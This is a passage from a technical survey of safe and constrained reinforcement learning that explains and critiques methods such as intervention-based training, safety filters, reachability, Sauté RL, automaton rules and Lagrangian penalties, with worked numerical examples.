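The speed limit is 0.25 metres per second and the most distant targets are 2.5 metres away, so the robot can reach them within 10 seconds only by moving at the limit the whole time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard the violations as an intended compromise between the speed limit and the task. The formula for δ leaves another loophole. It takes the maximum over all constraints, so a robot already breaking one limit badly can break others less badly without increasing δ.

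### Intervening before the harm

All the methods so far let the agent learn from violations. If a violation is expensive, the designer may prefer to stop the agent beforehand. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do this with a backup policy, a known way of behaving that is probably safe from the starting state but need not accomplish anything. Their algorithm, SAILR, works as follows:

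1. The agent proposes an action.
2. SAILR estimates the risk of taking that action once and then switching to the backup policy, and subtracts the risk of switching at once. The difference is the action's advantage, which here measures extra danger.
3. If the advantage is above a threshold, the backup policy takes over and guides the robot to safety.
4. The learning algorithm receives a different record, in which the episode ended at the proposed action with a reward of −1.

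The intervention thus becomes an artificial terminal state with a penalty of 1, however bad the real harm would be. Such a small penalty can work because the task rewards lie between 0 and 1, so continuing is worth at least 0, while triggering an intervention is worth −1. An optimal agent therefore avoids interventions as long as it always has an acceptable action. A deterministic backup policy provides one, since its own action adds no danger. The risk gap doesn't enter the calculation because the rule depends only on the state and the proposed action, so the agent never has to weigh a small difference in risk against a large reward.

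Wagener and colleagues then give two guarantees for a suitable class of intervention rules. If the learned policy's return in the artificial task is within ε of the best possible, then

shortfall in task return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε.

P is the probability that the policy used for comparison, such as the best constrained one, would trigger an intervention. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 1 per cent, the interventions can reduce the return by up to 2 points. If P is 50 per cent, the bound is 100, the same as the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The risk guarantee needs very accurate learning. At ε = 1, a policy is within 1 point of the optimum, a gap of at most 1 per cent of the maximum return, but the guarantee allows any probability of failure.

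The guarantee holds without the intervention mechanism, so a designer can remove the mechanism after training. But the guarantee covers discounted risk, and it assumes that unsafe states are absorbing and that the agent earns nothing there. To apply it to an agent that might hit a vase, the designer would have to treat the first collision as final.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) uses no penalty. The theory starts from a "safe set", the counterpart of the viability kernel for tasks with randomness. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in this set. A perfect safety filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The agent trains and operates with the filter always on, and treats it as part of the environment.

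Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the best attainable performance, despite a common concern that filters get in the way of learning, for instance by repeatedly overriding unsafe actions. The filter turns any policy into a safe one and leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can achieve exactly the same returns as safe policies. A policy within ε of the best return with the filter is therefore within ε of the best safe policy. Algorithms that converge on ordinary discounted tasks with bounded rewards also converge with the filter in place.

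In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, they report no violations during training and final performance at least as good as without a filter. The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set and a perfect filter to exist. Building such a filter requires knowing the whole safe set and which actions might take the agent out of it. A more restrictive filter can still be safe, but the agent may lose access to the best safe policy. If every policy carries some risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply. Unlike SAILR, the method gives no guarantee once the designer removes the filter.

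### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Control engineers often measure safety by a margin m(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. They then score a run by its lowest margin instead of a sum of penalties. The best attainable score from state s is

V(s) = min{m(s), max over actions of V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. In words, the worst moment of a run is either the present one or the worst one still to come. If a path has margins of 3, 1 and 2, working backwards gives scores of 2, 1 and 1. This is the basic recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the equation that describes the same problem in continuous time.

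In a deterministic task, V(s) is positive exactly when the agent can avoid every unsafe state, so the designer doesn't need to choose a penalty. The same approach works when the agent also has a goal. Let h(s) be positive only at the goal. The reach-avoid recursion is

V(s) = min{m(s), max{h(s), max over actions of V(s′)}}.

The sign of the result again shows whether the agent can succeed, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the reach-avoid objective with a sum of discounted costs in a simple navigation problem. It attributes the sum's problems to sums being only "proxies" for reaching the goal safely, which the reach-avoid objective encodes exactly.

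Learning algorithms usually add discounting to make the recursion converge, which can spoil this property. A common form is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min{m(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

The ramp leads into lava after 100 steps. If the margin is 1 on the ramp and −1 in the lava, the score k steps before the lava is 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, the score at the top of the ramp is about +0.27, so the agent would classify that state as safe even though a crash is certain. The score there is correctly negative only when γ is above about 0.993. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted recursion that does not move the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and tests it on two small control problems, including a simple model of a car.

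Reach-avoid has another gap, because it ignores everything that happens after the agent reaches the goal. An aircraft could fly into its target airspace at an angle that makes a crash inevitable and still count as successful. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, solve the stricter problem of reaching a goal while always avoiding obstacles. They first calculate the avoid score, V_A(s), from the first recursion in this section. They then use the reach-avoid recursion with h(s) replaced by

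min{h(s), V_A(s)}.

Reaching the goal now counts only if the agent can stay safe afterwards. If one part of the goal has h = 1 but V_A = −1, its combined score is −1, so the agent looks for another part from which it can recover.

The best action can depend on the past. Suppose a minor hazard lies between a robot and its target. If the robot has already visited the target, it should avoid the hazard, but otherwise it may have to cross it. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add the best goal score so far and the lowest margin so far to the state, and prove that adding more history doesn't help. Like the first-entry flag, the lowest margin records whether the agent has entered an unsafe state, but it also records how bad the violation was.

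Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns the scores for avoiding obstacles and for the whole task at the same time. They compared it with ten other methods on simulated robots and an F-16, using 1,000 test runs. It came first or second in success rate in every task. Most of the other methods often reached the goal or avoided the obstacles, but few regularly did both.

The theory covers only deterministic tasks, so Sharpless and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated running robot subject to random disturbances. When the robot had to reach a goal while always avoiding obstacles, the method's peak success rate was 8 to 22 per cent higher than the next best method's at up to moderate noise. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are probably higher than a typical run would give.

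Randomness causes a more basic problem, because the sign of an average score no longer reliably shows whether a policy is safe. If the lowest margin is +1 in 90 per cent of runs and −5 in the rest, the average is +0.4, although one run in ten includes a violation. Measuring the margin on a different scale can also change which policy looks better in a random task, whereas in a deterministic one it leaves the sign unchanged. The algorithm also averages at every step instead of once at the end, and Sharpless and colleagues say that guarantees for random tasks need more work.

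A designer who wants to keep an ordinary task reward can add a penalty for the worst violation. The state records the worst violation so far, starting at zero. Whenever the robot exceeds that record, it receives a penalty of p times the increase. If the furnace robot first reaches 65 °C and later 90 °C, it receives penalties of 5p and then 25p, for a total of 30p, which is p times its worst excess. Because the total is always a sum of penalties given at individual steps, any standard algorithm can handle it. If severity comes in finitely many levels, the general inequality also applies, with the expected worst excess in place of the probability of harm. The agent then chooses policy A, whose average penalty is 3p, over policy B, whose average penalty is 5p. As with the first-entry flag, a robot that has reached 90 °C can return to that temperature without further penalty.

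## Can a limit on a whole trajectory be rewritten as an unsafe terminal state?

Adding a flag or a record of the worst violation to the state makes it possible to check for past violations from the current state alone. A limit on a total requires the state to store more information, namely the total so far. Suppose a robot inspects a damaged reactor with 50 locations. Each move exposes it to a whole number of units of radiation, and its total dose must never exceed 10 units. Whether a location is safe depends on the dose the robot has already absorbed, so a robot that has absorbed 2 units can safely enter a corridor that is forbidden to one that has absorbed 10.

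The designer can add the remaining dose to the state as follows:

1. The robot starts with 10 units remaining.
2. After each move, the designer subtracts the dose that the robot received.
3. If the result is below zero, the robot enters a new state, "exceeded", and the episode ends.

The remaining dose can take 11 values, from 0 to 10, at each of the 50 locations. With the "exceeded" state, this makes 50 × 11 + 1 = 551 states. A run breaks the limit in the original task exactly when it ends in the "exceeded" state in the enlarged one. That state works just like lava, so a large enough penalty for entering it makes every optimal policy safe. (If the real robot carries on after exceeding the limit, the designer can treat the overrun like a first violation with a flag.)

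Ending the episode at the first overrun is correct only because a dose is never negative. But a robot that has used too much battery charge halfway through a run can recharge before the end. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* that a designer can add a constant to every cost and raise the limit to match. If recharging restores at most 1 unit per step and every run lasts 100 steps, the designer can add 1 to each step's cost and 100 to the limit. No cost is then negative, and the same runs stay within the limit.

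In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) also assume that no later action can undo a violation, but here the designer knows neither the costs nor the limit. They train a model on runs labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the estimated probability that the run is safe. A step can lower this estimate but never raise it, so the estimate serves the same purpose as the remaining dose.

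### Why the agent has to see the remaining dose

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with 3 units of its dose limit remaining in half of its runs and 8 in the other half. A shortcut uses 5 units and saves 20 steps over a detour that uses none. A policy based only on location has to treat both cases alike. Always taking the shortcut exceeds the limit in half of the runs, and always taking the detour wastes 20 steps whenever 8 units remain. A policy that also uses the remaining dose can take the shortcut only when 8 units remain, which saves 10 steps on average over always taking the detour and never exceeds the limit. No penalty can produce this behaviour in an agent that can't distinguish the two cases.

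*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives an even smaller example. On each step, an agent can collect 1 point and continue, or stop. It should collect as many points as possible without its total exceeding 1. If this limit applies only to the average total, and the agent has no memory, the best policy without discounting is to continue with probability 1/2 on each step. The agent then collects nothing in half of its runs, exactly 1 point in a quarter, and more than 1 point in the remaining quarter. An agent that remembers its total collects 1 point and stops in every run.

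### What the larger state does to the penalty

ROSARL's penalty grows with the diameter D and shrinks as the risk gap widens, and adding the dose to the state changes both.

Since a proper policy in a deterministic task never repeats a state, an episode among 50 locations lasts at most about 50 steps. In the enlarged task, the robot can return to a location if its remaining dose has changed, so the upper limit rises to about 550 steps. But if every move uses at least 1 unit of the remaining dose, no episode can last more than 11 moves. The risk gap in a deterministic task is 1, because each policy either exceeds the dose limit or does not. With rewards between −1 and 0, a penalty above 550 is therefore always enough.

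Randomness can make the risk gap tiny. Suppose a robot must cross a leaking room 11 times. On each crossing, it can go straight across in 4 steps, with a 10 per cent chance of absorbing 1 unit, or walk round in 12 steps and absorb nothing. Each step earns a reward of −1. A robot that always goes straight across exceeds its limit of 10 units only if it absorbs a unit on all 11 crossings, which has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. A robot that always walks round has no risk, so the risk gap from the start is 10⁻¹¹. D is 132, and the formula gives a penalty of about 13 trillion.

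The exact threshold from the start is 80. While the robot has at least 1 unit left, it can go straight across without committing itself to any risk, because it can still walk round later. The only decision that matters is the last crossing after ten unlucky ones, where going straight across saves 8 steps and has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, which gives 8 / 0.1 = 80. From the start of the run, both the saving and the extra risk are ten billion times smaller, because the robot rarely gets into this position, but their ratio is still 80. The formula instead combines the tiny risk with the largest possible saving.

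A more useful bound uses m, the smallest positive amount by which a single action can raise the lowest attainable risk, as in the bound for discounted rewards. Without discounting, it is enough that

p > (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D / m.

In the leaking room, m is 0.1 and the bound is 1,320. It also covers robots that start with less than the full allowance.

The bound is finite as long as doses come in whole units. If each crossing gives a random dose anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot with 0.995 units of its allowance left before its last crossing has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. It goes straight across unless the penalty is above 1,600, and with slightly more allowance left the threshold is higher. Rounding every dose up to the next tenth of a unit restores a positive m and never lets the robot exceed the true limit. This takes 5,051 states instead of 551, and it can waste much of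 the allowance, because 100 steps with only a trace of radiation on each would count as 10 units.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues adapted the idea to modern learning algorithms in *Sauté RL* (2022), whose name is short for "safety augmented". The total safety cost must stay within a budget d on every run, with probability one. Their method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone:

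1. The remaining budget z starts at d.
2. After each step with safety cost l, the environment updates the budget to z′ = (z − l)/γₗ, where γₗ is the discount factor for safety costs.
3. The agent observes z along with the ordinary state.
4. While z is zero or more, the agent incurs the ordinary task cost. Once z is negative, it incurs a large cost n on every step instead.

Dividing by γₗ expresses the remaining budget in the current step's units. At γₗ = 0.9, a robot with 9 units left that incurs no cost on the next step then has 10 units, because costs one step later count for a tenth less. Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1 in their experiments, so the update was plain subtraction.

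In theory n is infinite, so any policy with a finite expected cost has zero probability of exceeding the budget, and the one with the lowest expected cost solves the original problem. For finite n, Sootla and colleagues prove that the lowest attainable cost approaches its value for infinite n as n grows, and that an optimal policy needs only the ordinary state and z. They don't calculate how large n has to be.

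For a finite task in which some policy always stays within the budget, the argument for discounted penalties fills this gap. Let task costs lie between 0 and c_max. Suppose that after any mistake, the discounted risk of exceeding the budget is at least ρ, even if the agent then behaves as safely as it can. The mistake costs at least ρn/(1 − γ), and staying safe costs at most c_max/(1 − γ), so it is enough that

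n > c_max / ρ.

For example, if a mistake has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a budget violation 20 steps later and γ = 0.99, then ρ is about 0.08 and n has to be about 12 times the largest task cost.

If no policy can guarantee staying within the budget, an infinite n gives every policy an infinite cost, so they cannot be ranked. A finite n allows a ranking, but policies that overrun later score better, as with the postponed crash. A single undiscounted penalty on entering an "exceeded" state avoids this.

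Sootla and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on two pendulum tasks, a robot arm and Safety Gym, with 5 seeds and 100 test runs per seed. On the pendulum swing-up task, they added it to three standard algorithms, and every test run stayed within the budget of 30. With no overruns in 500 runs, the true overrun rate could still be about 0.6 per cent. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the budget in some runs, as did Constrained Policy Optimisation. On the double pendulum, the methods that limited the average cost stayed under budget from some starting positions and exceeded it from others. In Safety Gym, the new method also had a few overruns, and its average task performance was worse than that of the methods that limited the average cost.

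They also removed one component at a time. Without the large cost n, the agent behaved much like an unconstrained one. Without z in its observations, the agent could not tell how much of its budget was left. On the double pendulum, it became too cautious, as one would expect, leaving much of the budget unused and doing worse at the task. On the swing-up task, removing z made little difference, because all runs started near the same position and had similar budgets left at each moment.

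With task costs between 0 and 1, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced some more. Sootla and colleagues attribute the extra overruns to numerical problems and note that the differences were small.

Because the budget is part of the state, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from some overruns. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept more runs within the limit. The method doesn't prevent overruns during training, and each extra limit adds a dimension to the state. In the reactor, a second limit with 11 levels would raise the number of states from 551 to 6,051.

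### Penalties that depend on the size of the overrun

Sauté RL applies the same penalty n whether a robot exceeds its dose limit by 1 unit or by 20. Jiang and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they make the penalty proportional to the total. The agent receives no penalty until a run exceeds the limit. It then receives a penalty of λ times the cost accumulated so far, followed by λ times each further cost. With a limit of 10, the penalties add up to 0 for a run that accumulates 10 units, 11λ for 11 units and 30λ for 30. Jiang and colleagues divide each penalty by γᵗ to cancel the discount.

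They use this penalty to keep the *expected* cost within a limit b. Let Ψ* be the best return without any limit and Ψ the best return when every run must respect the limit. Let K be the highest average cost that any policy can incur if runs over the limit count as zero. Then the optimal policy meets the limit on average if

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ) / (b − K).

The proof is similar to that of the general inequality. Some policy earns Ψ without any penalty, and no policy earns more than Ψ* before penalties, so the optimal policy's expected penalty is at most Ψ* − Ψ. Dividing this by λ bounds the contribution to average cost from runs that exceed the limit. Runs that stay within the limit contribute at most K, and the sum of the two contributions is at most b.

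The bound is useless when K equals b. In the reactor, this happens if some policy always absorbs exactly 10 units. The result also guarantees only that the policy meets the limit, not that it is the best policy that does.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, two routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. The average cost must be at most 4, and the agent must choose each route with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The agent prefers the third route once a Lagrange multiplier reaches 2.6. With their penalty, λ = 1.1 is enough, and they present the lower number as an advantage. But the two deterrents are nearly the same at these values, because the costly routes lose 5.2 points relative to the third under the multiplier and 5.5 under the penalty. Both methods earn 4 points on average at a cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). A policy that takes the costly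 routes half of the time would earn 5.5 points and still meet the limit.

For tail risk, the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. If the limit is 10 units, a run with 11 incurs λ and a run with 30 incurs 20λ. For every λ, the optimal policy under this penalty is also the best policy among those whose expected excess is at most some number β. The designer chooses λ, not β, and the theorem guarantees only that β is at most (Ψ* − Ψ)/λ, so finding the λ for a particular β takes trial and error.

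Limiting the expected excess limits the conditional value at risk, although the two are not quite the same. If the expected excess over b is at most β, the average cost over the worst share α of runs is at most b + β/α. With a limit b of 10 and an expected excess of 0.05, the worst 1 per cent of runs have an average cost of at most 15.

In 2024 experiments, Jiang and colleagues compared the approach with several constrained methods, using 5 runs each. In a gridworld with an average limit of 2, their two algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while a competing method earned more reward but reached more than twice the limit. In two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 15, their version of soft actor-critic (a standard algorithm for continuous control) had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. On a traffic-merging task with a tail-risk limit, it did slightly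 better than a specialised method.

These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the same algorithm also estimates future costs and selects only actions predicted to keep the total within the limit. Jiang and colleagues did vary λ in the gridworld, where values of 1, 5 and 10 worked well and 0.001 had about the same effect as no penalty.

### Keeping reward and cost apart

Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise both ways of putting the limit into the reward. A flat penalty such as n gives the agent little help in reducing an overrun it can't yet avoid. Jiang and colleagues' penalty is more informative, but imposing the whole accumulated cost in one step creates a jump at the limit, which a neural network has trouble approximating. In both methods, the value estimate mixes task reward with penalty, so the agent has to relearn it whenever the designer changes the size of the penalty.

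They also cite a theoretical objection from Ávila Pires and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that dynamic programming cannot optimise an all-or-nothing score on the total in infinite discounted problems. Dynamic programming, which underlies most reinforcement learning, works out long-run values by looking one step further at a time. Suppose an agent collects 1 point per step at γ = 0.9. Its discounted total is exactly 10 over an infinite run but below 10 after any finite number of steps. If the score is 1 for a total of at least 10 and 0 otherwise, the calculation gives 0 at every stage, although the correct answer is 1. A score that changes smoothly with the total avoids this problem because the small amount still to come can change the score only slightly.

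The objection matters when a designer scores an infinite discounted total directly as acceptable or unacceptable. It doesn't affect Sauté RL with a finite n, because the objective is then an ordinary discounted sum of bounded costs, which dynamic programming can optimise. It also doesn't affect the reactor, because the reactor has finitely many states, the doses are not discounted, and the "exceeded" state ends the episode.

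Moghimi and Ávila Pires's own method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps the remaining budget in the state but leaves reward and cost as separate signals. The agent learns the whole probability distribution of its future cost, not just the average. It then calculates the expected excess over the budget and weighs this against the expected reward, using a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the budget. Formally, UCP requires the expected excess to be zero, which means every run must stay within the budget. In practice, it allows a small expected excess, and the agent can still learn from near misses which direction is better.

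They report that UCP matched or outperformed the competing methods, including Sauté RL and early termination, in six Safety Gymnasium tasks about speed limits, and outperformed all of them by a large margin in 16 navigation tasks. The benchmark's limit is an average cost of 25. In one task, a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, and they compared variants of their method with a budget of 25:

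| Variant | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on average cost, trained for this budget only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Limit on average cost, budget not in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

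The last two rows are nearly the same, so adding the budget to the state did little by itself when the limit applied to the average. Limiting the excess made overruns much rarer. By the benchmark's own measures, however, the simplest variant did better than UCP, with a higher return and an average cost under 25. It also beat the best earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite for this task, a return of 29.08. Much of UCP's advantage over its competitors in this task therefore seems to come from the underlying learning algorithm. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that UCP benefits from design choices such as learning the whole distribution.

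UCP did substantially worse when the remaining budget was discounted as in the general form of Sauté RL, which divides the budget by γ at every step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that this repeated division makes early costs grow until the agent must handle an enormous range of budgets. At γ = 0.99, the division would multiply a budget by about 23,000 over 1,000 steps. They have no proof that the undiscounted version is better, and they name the lack of theory as the method's main limitation.

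### Rules about the order of events

A designer can handle a rule about order in the same way, with a different kind of record. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a grid based on the game Minecraft in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In one version, lava is off limits until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it can build a bridge. A small finite-state machine, or automaton, can keep track of this rule:

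| Present stage | Event | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| No wood | Collects wood | Has wood |
| Has wood | Visits workbench | Has bridge |
| No wood, or has wood | Touches lava | Rule broken |
| Has bridge | Touches lava | Has bridge |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged. The "rule broken" stage is a rejecting sink: no later event leads back to an acceptable stage. The designer adds the current stage to the agent's state and treats the rejecting sink as an unsafe terminal state. On a grid of 50 squares, this gives 3 × 50 + 1 = 151 states. The agent doesn't need to build the whole enlarged task in advance, since the automaton can update its stage as events happen.

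The automaton responds only to what the agent detects. If a robot mistakes lava for rock, the automaton stays in an acceptable stage even though the lava is destroying the robot.

Omi and colleagues claim to prove that, if a safe policy exists, any penalty lower than the task reward makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. This would remove the need for ROSARL's formula, but in the proof they treat the task reward as constant and count a run that breaks the rule as if it received the penalty from the first step.

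The theorem fails when rewards vary. Suppose an agent can earn 0 forever, or pick up a gem worth 10 on a ledge. If it takes the gem, it is certain to fall into lava on the next step and receive −1 per step from then on. At γ = 0.9, taking the gem has a return of 10 − 9 = 1, so the optimal policy breaks the rule even though the penalty is lower than every task reward. The penalty must exceed about 1.11 per step to make avoiding the gem optimal. A designer who uses an automaton therefore still needs one of the bounds that account for rewards, delays and risk.

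Omi and colleagues started training with simple rules, such as never touching lava, and introduced the exceptions later. Over 10 runs on the grid, this led to fewer violations during training and a higher return than training with the final rule from the start. The results were similar in a first-person shooting game, where a larger penalty also reduced the number of violations during training.

### Rules that no finite run can break

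The rule "The robot must eventually reach the charger" has no rejecting state, because however long the robot has wandered, it could still reach the charger later. "The robot must visit the charger infinitely often" is harder still, because no finite run can satisfy or violate it. Whatever the robot has done so far, it could still visit infinitely often or never visit again.

Logicians write such rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a standard classification:

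- Safety rules require that something always holds, such as "never touch lava". A finite run is enough to show a violation.
- Guarantee rules require that something eventually happens, such as "reach the charger". A finite run is enough to show success.
- Finitary rules are both at once, because a fixed number of steps always settles them. "Stay out of the lava for the next 100 steps" is an example.

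Only safety rules can always be rewritten as unsafe terminal states. The simplest way to convert an "eventually" rule is to add a deadline. If the robot must reach the charger within 100 steps, the state can include a clock, and running out of time becomes an unsafe terminal state. This changes the rule, since a robot that arrives after 101 steps now counts as a failure. Alternatively, a designer who knows the environment can mark places from which the robot can't reach the charger, such as a deep pit, as unsafe terminal states. This catches some failures early but misses a robot that could reach the charger and never does.

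Yang and colleagues prove that even safety rules are hard to learn by a standard test of learning efficiency, PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability. A rule passes this test if some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the task and the required accuracy. Of the rules expressible in linear temporal logic, only the finitary ones pass.

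The argument uses two tasks. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability x, the other leads to a bad state with probability x, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The tasks differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which action is good. If x is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1 per cent chance of leaving in 10,000 attempts. For any fixed number of attempts, x can be so small that the algorithm can't reliably tell the two tasks apart.

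The same problem arises whether the rule is "eventually reach the good state" or "never reach the bad state", and the second rule bans an unsafe terminal state. The ROSARL theorem is compatible with the result of Yang and colleagues because a penalty can make the safe policy optimal without ensuring that an agent finds it in a reasonable time.

A known upper limit on the diameter D helps in this example. The agent leaves the starting state after 1/x steps on average, so if D is at most 1,000, x is at least 0.001. About 3,000 attempts are then enough to observe an exit with at least 95 per cent probability. Yang and colleagues list such assumptions about the environment as one way around their result. Other ways are to use only rules with a fixed horizon or to accept a weaker guarantee.

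### A safety budget for generated text

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté RL to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A separate model assigns a safety cost to the unfinished response, and the system subtracts this cost from a budget as the text grows. If the budget runs out, the response receives a very large cost in place of its task score.

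InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It generates several continuations, and a small network called a critic helps it choose among them. The critic receives the language model's internal state and the remaining budget, and estimates how well a continuation will turn out.

The ordinary state here is the text so far, which contains the whole past, unlike a robot's location. In principle, the agent could therefore compute its remaining budget from that state. The critic is a small network, and giving it the budget directly means it doesn't have to reconstruct it from the text.

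Ji and colleagues prove that a policy with finite expected cost in the enlarged problem is safe with probability approaching one. In their experiments, 91.04 per cent of responses were safe with Alpaca-7B, which had no special safety training, and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The Alpaca-7B result is well short of the guarantee, which applies to an exact solution, not to a learned critic that compares a limited number of continuations. Even an exact solution would be safe only according to the model that assigns the costs, so a harmful sentence that this model scores at zero would use none of the budget.

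## Can a fixed penalty enforce a limit on average cost or on the chance of failure?

A designer can mark a state as unsafe when a run's total dose exceeds a limit, but no single state violates a limit on average cost. A penalty on each unit of cost can still keep the average under the limit, but it usually makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

Suppose an agent makes the same choice again and again. Action A earns 1 and has a cost of 1, action B earns 0 and has no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. The best policy takes A 30 per cent of the time and earns 0.3 per choice. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0:

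| Penalty λ | The agent's choice | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Indifferent | Anything from 0 to 1 | Same as the reward |
| Above 1 | Never A | 0 | 0 |

A penalty above 1 enforces the limit, but the agent then uses none of what the limit allows. At exactly 1, the best policy within the limit is optimal, but so is every other policy, including the one that always takes A.

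It is easy to calculate a penalty that is large enough to enforce a limit b. Let J(π) be the task return of a policy π and C(π) its expected cost, and let σ be any policy whose cost is below b. If π is optimal under the penalty, then J(π) − λC(π) is at least J(σ) − λC(σ), which rearranges to

C(π) ≤ C(σ) + [J(π) − J(σ)] / λ.

The right-hand side is at most b if

λ ≥ (J_max − J(σ)) / (b − C(σ)),

where J_max is the highest return without any limit. In the example, with "always B" as σ, this gives 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Such a penalty works as a safeguard, but it doesn't find the best policy within the limit. Jiang and colleagues' penalty on runs that exceed a limit has the same shortcoming.

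Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the random choices that a constrained task often requires. A task without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy. A fixed penalty turns a constrained task into an unconstrained one, so a random policy can be optimal only if some deterministic policy does equally well.

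### What the right price reveals

The standard way to look for the price λ is the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, maximising this is the same as maximising the return with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, because the term λb is the same for every policy. Let d(λ) be the highest value that any policy reaches. d(λ) is never below the best return within the limit, because the second term does not lower the value of a policy that respects the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises d(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the limit.

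In the example, d(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.3λ, which is 1 at λ = 0, 0.65 at λ = 0.5, 0.3 at λ = 1 and 0.6 at λ = 2. The minimum, 0.3, equals what the best policy earns, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that, for a general class of policies, the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. The two values are approximately equal when the policies come from a sufficiently rich family, such as large neural networks. The dual problem is convex and has only one variable per limit, so finding the right penalty weights is comparatively easy.

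The gap is zero because an agent can pick one of two policies at random at the start of a run, which makes its expected return and cost weighted averages of theirs. This mixing also explains why a fixed penalty is not enough. In a finite task, it makes the plot of the best attainable return against cost a series of straight segments, with deterministic policies at the corners. For most fixed penalties, the best policy is at a corner. When the penalty per unit of cost equals the slope of a segment, every point on that segment scores equally well. If the limit falls between two corners, the right penalty therefore makes the whole segment between them optimal, but doesn't determine which point on it meets the limit exactly. In the example, the whole plot is one segment of slope 1 from "never A" to "always A".

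Paternain and colleagues warn that a zero gap doesn't mean that the problem can always be solved. They also call the constrained and weighted problems equivalent because both trace the same set of best compromises. That is true of the set as a whole, but a designer with a specific limit needs the compromise that meets it.

### Putting the price into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the problem in a task with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, while maximizing its time in R₀. One optimal policy always chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

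Let each step in R₀ earn 1, each step in R₁ earn λ₁ and each step in R₂ earn λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in the place with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same. No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements.

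Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state:

1. In training, the agent learns how to act for every combination of multipliers. For each combination this is an ordinary task with a weighted reward.
2. In operation, the multipliers start at zero, and the agent follows the policy for their present values for a fixed number of steps.
3. The system then raises the multiplier of every requirement that the agent fell short of, and lowers the others, though never below zero.
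4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the agent operates.

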